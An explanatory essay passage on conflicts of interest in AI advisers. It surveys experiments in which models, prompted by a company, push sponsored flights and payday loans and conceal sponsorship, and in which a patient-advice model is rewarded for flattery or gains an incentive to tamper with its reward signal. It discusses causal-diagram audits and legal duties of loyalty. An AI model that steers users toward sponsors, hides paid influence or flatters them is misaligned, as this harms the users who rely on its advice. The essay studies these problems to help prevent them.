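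Telling the models whose interests to serve had mixed effects. When told to act only in the customer's interests, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but few stopped completely. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often after any such instruction, even one to serve only the customer, and in many cases over 90% of the time. A company that wanted a loyal adviser would have to test its prompt, because a well-meant instruction could have the opposite effect.

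### Richer users, worse advice

The researchers also varied how well-off the users were. Some were described as, for example, a neurosurgeon or a partner in a consulting firm, and others as a warehouse worker or a single parent. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the better-off users and 48.6% of the others. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 62 percentage points. Reasoning before answering widened the gap. On average, it raised the rate for better-off users by 17.5 points and appeared to lower it for poorer users by 9, though the fall wasn't statistically significant.

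To separate the possible reasons for a recommendation, Wu and colleagues told the models how much money the user had, from $400 to $200,000, and whether the website's commission was 1%, 10% or 20%. They then fitted a regression. Let $c_s$ be the price of the sponsored flight, $c_n$ the price of the other, $w$ the user's money and $r$ the commission rate. The log-odds that the model recommends the sponsored flight are

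$$\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r c_s$$

The first term, $\alpha$, is the model's base tendency to recommend the sponsored flight. The second depends on how much the user loses by paying more, as a share of the user's money, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the model responds to that loss. The third depends on the company's commission, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model responds to it.

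If one flight costs $1,350 and another costs $600, the extra $750 is 15% of a $5,000 budget but less than 0.4% of a $200,000 one. The company's commission on the $1,350 flight rises from $13.50 at a rate of 1% to $270 at 20%. Because these quantities are on very different scales, the researchers divided each by its standard deviation before comparing the coefficients.

When models reasoned before answering, $\beta$ was larger than $\gamma$ in 20 of the 22 models for which the paper gives both. For GPT-5.1, $\beta$ was 0.81 and $\gamma$ was 0.35, so improving the user's position by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a sponsored recommendation by about 2.2, while improving the company's position by one standard deviation multiplied them by about 1.4. For Gemini 3 Pro, the company's gain made almost no difference.

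The effect of commission is hard to measure in models that nearly always recommend the sponsored flight, because a higher commission can't raise the rate much further. The models may also be responding to the user's money in the company's interest. The regression assumes that users buy whatever the model recommends. But when users could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the sponsored one just 21.4% of the time, and Wu and colleagues think this was because the models inferred that a sale was unlikely. A model working purely for the company would do the same, and would recommend expensive flights most strongly to people who could pay for them. So $\beta$ may overstate the weight these models give to the user's interests.

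By Thompson's criteria, a conflict of interest is more severe when the secondary interest is larger. That makes sense for a paid human adviser, such as a surgeon, who keeps the money. The models in this experiment kept nothing, and most of them changed their advice little when the company stood to earn 20 times as much. A company that earns 1% on a sale could therefore bias its adviser as much as one that earns 20%, if it writes a prompt to do so. The size of the payment helps us guess whether the company will write such a prompt. To predict the advice, we would need to see the prompt and know how the model responds to prompts like it.

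### A sentence from the user

A month later, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models that the first study hadn't covered, and on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which it had. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% to 81%. All ten recommended it more often to better-off users.

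The size of the commission again had little effect. For a user with $5,000, GPT-3.5 recommended the sponsored flight 71% of the time at a commission of 1%, 70% at 10% and 71% at 20%. The rate could have gone much higher, so a ceiling effect can't explain this result. With the commission held at 1%, increasing the user's money from $500 to $200,000 raised the rate from 15% to 93%.

Maier and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5's base tendency, at 0.81, was close to the original estimate of 0.86, but this match is doubtful because the two figures appear to use different scales. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The 0.86 appears to be a probability, since a companion table in the first paper labels a nearly identical value that way.

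Both studies used a language model to judge the replies, and the exact rates depend a good deal on which model was used. On one set of 1,000 replies, GPT-4o classified 47% as sponsored recommendations and the smaller GPT-4o-mini classified 71%. The gap between judges was even wider for concealment, which GPT-4o found in 33% of another set of replies and an open model found in 5%. The 65% average from the first study, which also relied on GPT-4o, is therefore less certain than it looks.

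In the new part of the study, the researchers tested what users could do for themselves by adding one of four short requests to the user's message and leaving the company's prompt unchanged. The table shows how often the models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user adds | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
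| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The user's request for a table nearly eliminated the effect, although one small model still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. For GPT-4o, the request reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero, while telling the model in the company's system prompt to serve only the customer reduced them to 26%.

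The winning request asked for a table but, despite the paper's title, it also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule worked almost as well without the table. The flights differed mainly in price, so the user could say in advance how to choose. Our patient can't, because picking the cheapest treatment would be a poor rule for a bad back, and a patient who knew the right rule would have little need for an adviser.

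Maier and colleagues stress harmful products as a different exception. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o promoted payday loans to users in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that people in this position can't shop around, so only safety training would protect them. They didn't try the four requests on these users, so this claim is untested. They also counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so a warning against such loans would count as a promotion. After reading 30 replies, they estimated the overcount at below 2%, but that sample is too small to establish such a low figure.

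### Sponsors the company may not know about

Companies that run outside tools can slip paid recommendations into a model's advice, just as the business that deploys the model can. Many AI agents call such tools, for example a shopping search, and whoever runs the tool can put paid items in the results. In our second diagram, this adds another arrow into the advice, from a party with its own earnings. Even if the clinic's system prompt were neutral, the patient could still hear about a brace because its maker paid to appear in the search results.

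Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, measured how common this is. In November 2026, they examined 101,363 publicly accessible servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to other software. Only 0.57% showed evidence of advertising, although the survey couldn't cover servers that require a login. But the ads they found were poorly marked. Of 6,499 ads, 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and 42.2% included none of the five kinds of information the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name.

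A labelled ad may still reach the user without its label, because the model reads the results and then writes its own answer. Wu and colleagues found that models tend to leave out sponsorship, and that tendency would matter here too. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard note to each paid item. The user's app would display the note regardless of what the model wrote.

### Advertising beside the answer

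OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, by contrast began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By late August, the ads were earning $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, which covered 89 countries.

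OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads are clearly labelled and "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It repeated the promise in October, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and said it tries to keep ads out of conversations where people are emotionally vulnerable. Pouryousef and colleagues cite one audit that found ChatGPT showed its ads separately, below the answer. The flight experiments therefore don't describe ChatGPT's advertising. Their setup is closer to an assistant on a booking site or a clinic's own website, where the model that answers has also been told about the sponsors.

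Since May 2025, Google has shown ads on desktop in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Maier and colleagues report that Google had extended these ads to eleven more countries by December 2025.

In terms of our diagram, OpenAI promises that no arrow runs from an advertiser's payment to the answer. If the company keeps this promise, an advertiser can't buy a better recommendation. But a path may still run from the answer to the company's earnings. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that works out what a user wants over several turns of conversation and runs auctions for the ads. If an answer gets the user comparing products, the next turn may be worth more to advertisers. OpenAI could then gain by training ChatGPT to steer conversations towards shopping, even though no advertiser influenced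 the answers.

There is no evidence here that OpenAI does this, and the company says it optimises answers for helpfulness. But separating ads from answers doesn't settle the question. An outsider would also need to know whether advertising revenue, or something closely tied to it such as the time users spend talking to the model, affects how OpenAI trains its models or chooses which ones to release. If it does, the problem would again be in training, as it was with users' approval.

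### A duty of loyalty

If the interest belongs to a company, the law can place a duty on that company. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose treating the developers and deployers of AI agents as fiduciaries. Fiduciaries, such as lawyers and trustees, must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own.

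They think disclosure is useful but not enough. A consumer needs time, attention and skill to use it, and an alternative if the terms are bad. With an AI agent, the consumer may also never see the options the agent passed over. The experiments on human advisers give this view some support, because disclosure did little to protect listeners.

Genasci Smith and colleagues propose requiring companies to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence an agent's decisions. Companies also couldn't steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. They would need informed consent to use an agent's data for anything beyond the user's instructions, and specific consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions. The duties would fall on companies because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay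 damages. The group wants Congress to impose these duties because it doubts that courts would do so under existing law.

One objection is that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, who may profit from the steering that the law would forbid. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that healthcare and financial companies already manage duties to shareholders alongside duties to patients and clients, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority. These industries show that a company can manage both, but they also have licensing and specialist regulators, and few AI advisers are subject to either.

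It's also unclear whether everyone who gives advice should owe loyalty to the person they advise. Most customers understand that a shop assistant works for the shop, and don't feel betrayed when she recommends the shop's own brand. A booking site could argue that its chatbot has the same role. Much depends on what users have been led to expect. Wu and colleagues point out that people commonly assume a chatbot's answers are roughly objective, which few of us assume about a salesperson. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with fields such as healthcare and finance, where people already expect loyalty from a human adviser.

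The proposal also might not cover advice at all. It applies only when an agent acts for a user with delegated authority, for example by booking a hotel. A patient who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation, and then decides for herself, hasn't delegated anything. The clinic's biased prompt could therefore fall outside the duty, although it might still break rules against deceptive advertising. Guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, already call for disclosure of connections that could affect the credibility of an endorsement. Genasci Smith and colleagues think these guidelines should apply to AI agents in theory, but say it isn't clear whether regulators will enforce them.

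Enforcement would be hard even where the duty applied. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users usually can't see this kind of disloyalty, and that each user would lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. They recommend that companies also report harmful incidents to the FTC. A regulator with access to a company's system could go further by using the method of the flight experiments. It could change which airline the prompt names as a sponsor, keep everything else the same, and check whether the recommendation changes to match. This would test how the adviser responds to the company's interest without anyone having to judge which flight was better.

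A bill in Congress, the AI AGENT Act, would create some duties of this kind. Senator Mark Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), introduced it on 21 July as S. 5051. The Stanford brief, published in August, still calls it a discussion draft. The bill would let people appoint registered AI agents to deal with large online platforms for them, and Warner's office (2026) says these agents would have to act in users' best interests. *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, a summary of the June version, lists duties that a contract couldn't waive, a ban on self-dealing with users' financial accounts and a ban on using their data for advertising.

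Like the Stanford proposal, the bill is about agents that act for people, so it may do little for someone who only wants advice. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, a member of the next one will have to introduce it again.

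## Can the person relying on the advice carry out this check?

A regulator might one day test AI advisers by changing their instructions and comparing the advice, but a patient who needs advice this week can't wait for that. With a human expert, the patient can often start checking for conflicts of interest alone. Goldman notes that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out.

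To begin a similar check on an AI adviser, the patient would need to know what information the model had during training, what its graders rewarded, and how its answers affected the reward. Even the company may not know this.

### What the patient would need to know

Free software can do the calculation for the person relying on the advice. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a library that applies the four graphical tests. The user enters the diagram's arrows and names the decision and the utility, and the library lists the variables for which the diagram admits each incentive. If the user also enters the functions and probabilities, it works out an optimal policy. The library may need some maintenance, since ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in August 2025 that its code had last changed in September 2023.

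The diagram of our surgery adviser has eight arrows, which would take a few minutes to type in. Knowing that those eight are right and that no others belong there is much harder. The six variables form 15 pairs, so seven pairs have no arrow, and each missing arrow is an assumption. For example, we left out an arrow between reassurance and the outcome because we assumed that feeling reassured doesn't help a bad back recover, which a doctor might dispute. Neither the patient nor the engineer who trained the model can settle this.

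*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, because it starts from a causal graph someone has already supplied. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) write in *Discovering Agents* that the causal model is often "just assumed by the modeler without much justification".

### Finding a stake and ruling one out

A patient who discovers that a surgeon has a stake has a reason to trust the surgeon less. Finding no stake is weaker evidence, because the surgeon may have one that she hasn't disclosed. A causal influence diagram gives stronger evidence when it shows no path, because that rules influence out, whereas an arrow shows only a possible influence. Everitt and colleagues write in their work on reward tampering that "a diagram can only be used to assert the absence of instrumental goals".

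An AI company could in principle offer its users a proof that the best policy for its AI's objective gains nothing by, say, reassuring them. A surgeon can only list her interests and ask patients to believe that the list is complete. But the company's proof also depends on completeness, because the causal influence diagram must include every relevant arrow.

A diagram can sometimes also narrow down the reason for an incentive. Suppose the adviser asks the patient one question before making its recommendation, and the answer affects the rating only through that recommendation. The adviser's only reason to influence the answer is then to make it more informative, according to a rule given by Everitt and colleagues. The patient could therefore take the question as a real attempt to learn something, although the adviser might use the answer to flatter.

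### When an arrow is missing

Suppose the company decides to reward recovery alone, and publishes a diagram with no arrow from reassurance to the rating. On that diagram, the tests rule out any incentive to respond to the patient's favourite treatment or to reassure the patient. But the company measures recovery with a questionnaire. Patients always report recovery if they got the treatment they wanted and it was the better one for them. They report it 60% of the time if they got the better treatment but didn't want it, and 70% of the time if they got the treatment they wanted but would have done better with the other.

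Half of the patients favour the better option to begin with, so the average rewards are

$$\text{always the better option: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.80$$

$$\text{always the favourite: } 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.85$$

The optimal policy is to flatter, although the company's published diagram appears to rule this out. The company left out an arrow from reassurance to the questionnaire answers, so the tests gave the wrong result even though they were applied correctly.

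Kenton and colleagues found a similar problem in a published example, the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks instead of real ones. As we saw, this design fails if the predictor learned from people who had already read other posts, but the published diagram looks the same whether or not it did. To show the difference, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which stands for the rule that determines the variable. If people reacted to posts differently, a predictor trained on their past clicks would make different predictions, and a recommender trained on those predictions would choose different posts. So the recommender's policy depends on how posts change people's opinions, but this dependence is between rules, so an ordinary diagram doesn't show it.

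They conclude that we can trust the graphical tests only if nothing in the model influences the rules for variables other than the agent's decisions. They think this assumption is often reasonable, but it looks less so for language models, because the grader is often a reward model trained on people's past preferences. If those people had reacted differently to flattery, the reward model would have learned a different rule.

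An analyst can also overlook an agent. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem with a common design in which a critic estimates the reward from each action and an actor follows the critic's advice. The system as a whole is trying to influence both the state of the world and the actual reward. But it seems reasonable to draw only the critic as an agent, with accurate estimates as its utility. Neither the state of the world nor the actual reward then lies on a path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the tests rule out a control incentive on either. Kenton and colleagues show that the incentive reappears in a simpler diagram that treats the actor and critic as one agent.

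A cautious analyst might respond by including every arrow that might belong. An extra arrow may create a path from the decision to the rating but can't remove one, so it can't make the check miss a control incentive. Research on other uses of causal graphs has found a similar asymmetry between missing and extra arrows. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), on tracing faults to their causes, proves that a graph with too few arrows can exclude the true cause. In an experiment in *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), two wrong arrows widened the possible range of an effect from between 0.01 and 0.41 to between −0.35 and 0.67, which was less useful but still contained the correct range.

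If the analyst draws an arrow from every variable to every later one, the tests rule out little except influence on the past. Extra arrows into the decision can also mislead. If an analyst wrongly assumed that the system that recommends a daily calorie intake had access to the user's physical activity, the step count would appear to have no value of information, even though the system relies on it.

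### From incentives to belief

Suppose the patient has a complete and correct diagram of the surgery adviser. The patient still needs to know how far to believe its advice. Exercises are the better option for 80% of patients, so the patient starts out 80% confident in them. With the original weights, the adviser always recommends the patient's favourite, which is equally likely to be either option. The strength of its recommendation as evidence is the likelihood ratio

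$$\frac{P(\text{recommends exercises} \mid \text{exercises are better})}{P(\text{recommends exercises} \mid \text{the operation is better})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 1$$

A ratio of 1 leaves the patient's confidence at 80%. Goldman calls a source like this a "non-discriminating reflector". He used the term for experts who follow other experts, but it also fits a model that repeats the patient's own opinion.

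When the company swaps the weights, the adviser always recommends the better option, so the patient's confidence in exercises should go to 100% or 0%, depending on what it recommends. The diagram is the same before and after the swap. A patient who knew only the diagram couldn't tell whether to ignore the advice or rely on it completely.

A real model would probably fall somewhere in between. Let $k$ be the share of cases in which the adviser recommends the favourite when the other option is better, and suppose that it otherwise gives the right answer. If a patient who favours the operation hears the adviser recommend it, the patient's confidence in the operation should be

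$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8k}$$

This is 20% if $k = 1$, the same probability the patient started with. It rises to 33% if $k = 0.5$ and to 71% if $k = 0.1$. But if the adviser tells this patient to do exercises, the patient can be sure that exercises are better, whatever the value of $k$, because this adviser never contradicts a patient who is right. Real advisers also make honest mistakes, so a patient shouldn't be completely sure in practice.

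The patient can use this without a diagram. If they suspect flattery and know what they were hoping to hear, they can give little weight to agreement and much more to disagreement. They can also try a simple version of the testers' sycophancy check by asking in two separate conversations and favouring a different treatment in each. If the recommendation changes to match the treatment they favour, it is no evidence about either treatment.

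Telling the user which way the adviser is biased also helps. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports on short warnings shown to people before they talked to a persuasive model. One version said only that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can prompt them to manipulate. Another added that this particular AI had instructions to persuade the reader to agree, or to disagree, with a specific question. Most patients would find a warning like the second easier to use than a diagram, but only someone who has seen the AI's instructions can write it.

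### Choosing between two models

A patient can't use Goldman's rule to choose between two advisers with the same objective. Comparing the advisers' diagrams may not help either, because the diagrams may be identical even though one adviser flatters and the other doesn't. The patient would have a reason to prefer one adviser only if the diagrams differed, for example because one company had removed the arrow from reassurance to the rating.

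Asking both advisers may help, depending on how similar their training was. Suppose the patient favours the operation, and thinks each adviser is equally likely to be perfectly honest or a complete flatterer. If one adviser recommends the operation, the patient's confidence in it should rise from 20% to 33%. If a second adviser agrees, and its honesty is independent of the first one's, that confidence should rise to 50%. But if their training was so similar that either both are honest or both flatter, it should stay at 33%.

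If one adviser recommends exercises and the other recommends the operation, the patient knows that the one recommending exercises is honest, because a flatterer would have recommended the operation. The patient couldn't have learned this by comparing two identical diagrams.

### Who could draw the diagram

Kenton and colleagues would base diagrams on experiments instead of assumptions. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their example is a mouse on ice, which can go left or right to look for cheese. It slips to the opposite side 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. By going right, it finds the cheese with probability

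$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse time to learn this, the mouse starts going left. The mouse also changes direction if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice. The experimenter can conclude that the mouse wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way to get it.

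Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments like these recover the correct diagram under some strong assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally. To apply the method to our adviser, someone would have to change how patients react to advice and then train the model again. A finished model usually won't adapt to such a change, so Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as the agent. In the simplest version of their procedure, the experimenter tests every ordered pair of nodes to see whether changing the first affects the second while everything else stays fixed. The adviser has six variables and six mechanisms, which makes 132 pairs, although more efficient procedures exist.

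The experimenter also has to choose the variables, and if they leave out the real utility, the procedure labels that utility's causes as utilities instead. A company, or an auditor with permission to retrain the model, could do all this for a small system, but a patient couldn't. Outsiders who can only watch how a model behaves will learn less. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives theoretical bounds on what anyone can infer about an AI system's decisions, assuming that a well-specified causal model describes its behaviour.

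Language models can now draw these diagrams themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) had models build a diagram of each task with PyCID, consult it before acting, and revise it as they learned more. In a test with harmful computer code, GPT-4o refused 47% of the tasks with this method and 31% with an ordinary safety prompt. But in a test of phone tasks, some models completed fewer of the harmless ones with this method, mainly because they stopped to ask permission before reading the user's text messages.

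These results are evidence that drawing a diagram makes a model more careful, but not that the diagrams were accurate. The software checks a diagram for loops, disconnected parts and other structural faults. The company's diagram, which omits the questionnaire arrow, would pass because it has no loops and every variable connects to the rest. If the patient asks the adviser to draw a diagram of its own training, that diagram comes from the same source as the advice the patient is trying to check.

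### Trusting the person who draws it

The patient therefore has to trust whoever draws the diagram, and may want another expert to vouch for that person. Checks on human experts lead to the same regress. A patient who looks up a surgeon's shareholdings in a public register is trusting the people who keep the register, and one who relies on the surgeon's credentials is trusting the people who awarded them.

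The regress is worse with a diagram, because its contents are harder to check. A rival or a journalist could compare an entry in the register with the clinic's ownership records, and anyone can understand what the entry means. But whether an arrow should be missing from a diagram is usually esoteric in Goldman's sense, and much of the evidence belongs to the company whose model is being checked.

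Diagrams do give critics something more definite to challenge than a general assurance from the company, because they set out the company's assumptions one by one and anyone with the software can repeat the calculation. If a critic says that the company left out the effect of reassurance on the questionnaire, and the company has no answer, the patient can learn something from that without knowing any causal theory.

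An outside audit helps only if the auditor would have noticed a mistake. Goldman describes two ways a second expert can add evidence. She can reach her conclusion independently, for example by running her own experiment, or she can examine the first expert's reasons and look for objections he missed. Suppose the patient thinks 60% of published diagrams are complete. If the auditor approves every diagram, her approval should not change the patient's confidence. If she approves all the complete diagrams but only a quarter of the incomplete ones, the patient should be about 86% confident that a diagram she approves is complete.

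Published training information would be more useful to such an auditor than to the patient. It would be more useful still if the company published both what its objective rewards and how much weight it gives each reward.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) would instead base trust in AI systems on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour, all of which they consider verifiable. This is closer to checking an expert's track record than her interests. Most patients would still need someone else to check these qualities, but that person could test the model's answers without reconstructing how the company trained it.

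### Asking a model to judge someone else's motives

Children begin to track how accurate their informants are remarkably early, according to research summarised in *Under the Influence* (2026). A patient who finds it hard to judge how accurate a doctor is might, for example, ask an AI model how far to trust a surgeon who owns part of the clinic. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models discount claims from people who have something to gain.

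In the first experiment, two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a series of pictures, with one player given an easier version. The player with the harder version then saw either advice from the other player or that player's real answer, obtained by spying. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved their estimates further towards answers they had spied on than towards advice, as people do. They also moved their estimates further when the two players shared the reward than when the players competed for it.

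The second experiment used a mathematical model of how a rational listener treats a motivated speaker. The listener assumes that the speaker values each possible choice at

$$\lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S$$

where $R_L$ is what the listener gains from the choice, $R_S$ is what the speaker gains, and $\lambda$ measures how much the speaker cares about the listener. Suppose an unnecessary operation is worth 1 to the surgeon and −0.5 to the patient. Its value to the surgeon is then $1 - 1.5\lambda$, so she has a reason to recommend it unless $\lambda$ is above two thirds. A rational listener works backwards from this to decide how much the recommendation means.

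The researchers invented 16 speakers for each of three settings (finance, property and medicine) by combining four characters with four incentives. They asked the models how far they trusted each speaker, how much the speaker stood to gain, and how good the recommended option seemed. They then compared each model's opinion of the option with what a rational listener would conclude from the model's own ratings of trust and gain. A high correlation between the two means the model reasoned consistently from its own view of the speaker, but that view could still be wrong.

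The strongest models without extended reasoning did well, with correlations of about 0.8 to 0.9. Models that reason at length did worse. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the speaker addressed it directly, but −0.14 when it was helping a user decide, which is what our patient would want it to do.

For the third experiment, the researchers collected 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. The table compares the results with those for the invented speakers. The ranges cover four ways of asking the question, and the last column gives the results when the prompt included a reminder to consider the channel's intentions and incentives.

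| Model | Invented speakers | Real sponsorships | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | −0.01 to 0.12 | 0.14 to 0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.03 to 0.19 | 0.20 to 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.88 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.15 |

The models nearly stopped connecting their opinion of the product with their opinion of the seller. Even with the reminder, they generally did worse on longer messages, so other details may have distracted them. Wu and colleagues add that the models might have been judging how much the speaker knew about the product, a factor their mathematical model leaves out.

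These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But every speaker in the second and third experiments was a person with an ordinary incentive, such as a sponsorship deal. The study didn't test whether a model can work out what another AI adviser gained from its training. A patient who asks for this kind of help should at least mention the clinic's ownership and ask the model to take it into account.

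More recent research suggests that models may judge motives too charitably. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared motive ratings from people with those from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and found that the models reported less malice and more virtue than people did. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) also found that models can reach the same moral verdicts as people while attributing different motives to the behaviour. If this carries over to sales and medicine, a patient who asks such a model why a clinic keeps recommending operations may get an answer that is too charitable to the clinic.
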